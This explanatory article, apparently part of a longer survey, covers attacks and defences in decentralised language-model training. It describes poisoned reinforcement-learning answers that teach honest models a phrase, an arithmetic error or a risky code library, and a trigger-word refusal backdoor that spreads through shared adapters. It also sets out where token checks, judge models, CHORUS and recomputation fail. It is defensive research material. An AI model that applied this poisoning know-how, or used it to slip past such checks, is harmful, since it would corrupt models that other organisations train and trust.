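If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the right answer scores 1.73 and each of the others scores −0.58. The score applies to every word of an answer, so if a correct answer contains something harmful in its reasoning, training reinforces that too.

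In the main tests, one of four participants was malicious and the others trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics or programming. The researchers ran each experiment five times and tried two defences. In the token check, participants run each answer through their own copy of the model and reject it if any piece of text was not among the 50 most likely continuations. The judge defence uses a separate model with 14 billion parameters to read every answer and withhold the reward from suspicious ones.

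| What the honest models learned | Without defence | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| To insert an irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| To make a particular arithmetic mistake | About 90% | Did not stop it | Attack worked until round 50, then faded |
| To use an outside code library that an attacker could control | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
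| To write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The token check fails when the model could plausibly have written the bad answer itself, and it works only if everyone has the same model. The judge is more flexible but makes mistakes. In a separate test, it accepted 1.5% of the answers with false arithmetic and 3.8% of those with the irrelevant phrase, but only 75% of good honest answers. A larger judge accepted 37% of the answers with the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for the attack that neither defence stopped. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defences, for example by writing text that manipulates the judge.

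How the questions were chosen also made a difference. When everybody answered the same questions, the attack on phrases failed if the share of malicious participants was very low. The arithmetic attack lost little of its effect as the share of malicious participants fell when participants chose their own questions, because the attacker wrote all the answers to its questions.

### Backdoors in shared fine-tuning

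Organisations can also fine-tune an existing language model together on documents they cannot pool, such as clinical or legal records. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied this case with D-PSGD in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*. Participants keep the original model fixed and train and exchange only an adapter, a small add-on of about 80 MB.

The experiments had 16 participants, one of them malicious, and each participant had three neighbours. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The attacker's backdoor made a model refuse any request that contained a trigger word. As in earlier peer-to-peer training, the backdoor spread through averaging to participants who had never seen a poisoned example. In one setting, it had almost no effect for about the first 12 of the 24 rounds, then its effect rose steeply. By the end, the models of the attacker's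 neighbours refused 48% to 63% of triggered requests on average, and the worst-affected honest participant's model refused 78%.

Since language models respond to instructions, participants can test a neighbour's adapter by talking to it. The defence, CHORUS, runs two tests on every adapter:

- It shows the adapter an example of a refusal and counts how often the adapter copies it. Backdoored adapters copy refusals more readily. Everyone who received the same adapter shares their result, and the majority decides.
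- It collects phrases that the adapter may have memorised as refusals and measures how much more likely each becomes after the adapter has seen it as an example. A phrase that the adapter has memorised is already likely, so the example changes little. Suppose the log-probability per word rises from −4 to −1 in the receiver's own adapter, but only from −0.3 to −0.1 in the neighbour's. The gains are 3 and 0.2, and such a low ratio is a reason for rejection.

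The researchers ran the tests separately in one setting, where each caught just over 90% of the attacker's adapters and the tests together caught all of them. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, CHORUS cut refusals among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2% and rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. The best existing method the researchers could adapt rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

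The defence made training three to four times slower, mainly because it has to generate text. It also assumes that most of every participant's neighbours are honest and that everyone knows their neighbours' neighbours. The bigger limitation is that both tests look for refusals, so they offer little evidence about backdoors that make a model give false advice or write unsafe code. Participants must also be able to read and run each other's adapters, so they cannot hide them with secure aggregation, which is a real drawback for organisations whose documents are private. The method would not transfer easily to a pipeline, because a machine that holds a few layers cannot answer prompts on its own.

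### Recomputing the work

A more general approach is to have two machines do every task and compare the results. If the results differ, one of them is wrong. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues credit full duplication with perfect detection, but it halves the speed. In their comparison, it processed 6,483 pieces of text per second, while SENTINEL processed 12,966 and had an F1 score of 89.5%.

When two machines return different results for the same computation, a referee can decide which is right by asking both for their intermediate results, finding the first step where these differ and recomputing only that step. This works if at least one of the two machines is honest. If they collude, they can return the same wrong result.

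Recomputation also assumes that honest machines get exactly the same answer, but they may not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics cards may add numbers in different orders, and the results can drift apart over many steps. Organisers can either force every machine to use the same order, which slows training, or accept small differences, which lets an attacker make small changes undetected.

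Blagoev and colleagues suggest checking answers in reinforcement learning by exact recomputation, though they did not build this. If everyone has the same model, uses reproducible arithmetic and publishes the random seed behind each answer, any participant can regenerate an answer and reject the original if the two differ. The organisers would need to assign the seeds, since participants who picked their own could try many and submit the answer they liked best.

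Checking a random sample takes less computation but is slower to catch a cheat. If the organisers recheck 5% of the work, somebody who cheats at every step has only a 23% chance of being caught within five steps. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues found that some attacks can ruin training within a few steps, so sampling alone is too slow to stop them. It works better against people who skip work than against people who want to cause damage.

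### Deposits

Organisers can make sampling more effective by asking participants to stake a deposit, which they lose if a check shows that they cheated. Suppose somebody gains g by cheating on one task, loses a deposit D if caught, and faces a check with probability p. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

D > g · (1 − p) / p.

If 5% of tasks are checked, the deposit has to be more than 19 times the gain from skipping a task. If skipping a task saves one dollar, a deposit of 20 dollars is enough. Deposits also make fake identities expensive, because an attacker who joins under a thousand names has to pay a thousand deposits. The earlier scheme that ties trust to computing work has a similar effect, since a banned participant loses the record it worked to build.

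Deposits work only if the checks are accurate. If rounding differences or a dropped connection can look like cheating, honest participants will lose money and leave. Somebody also needs the authority to judge disputes and take deposits. If the participants decide by vote, most of the votes have to be honest.

The calculation also assumes that cheats only want to save work. Deterring a rival who would gain $10,000 from damaging the model would take a deposit of more than $190,000, which almost nobody with a home graphics card could pay.
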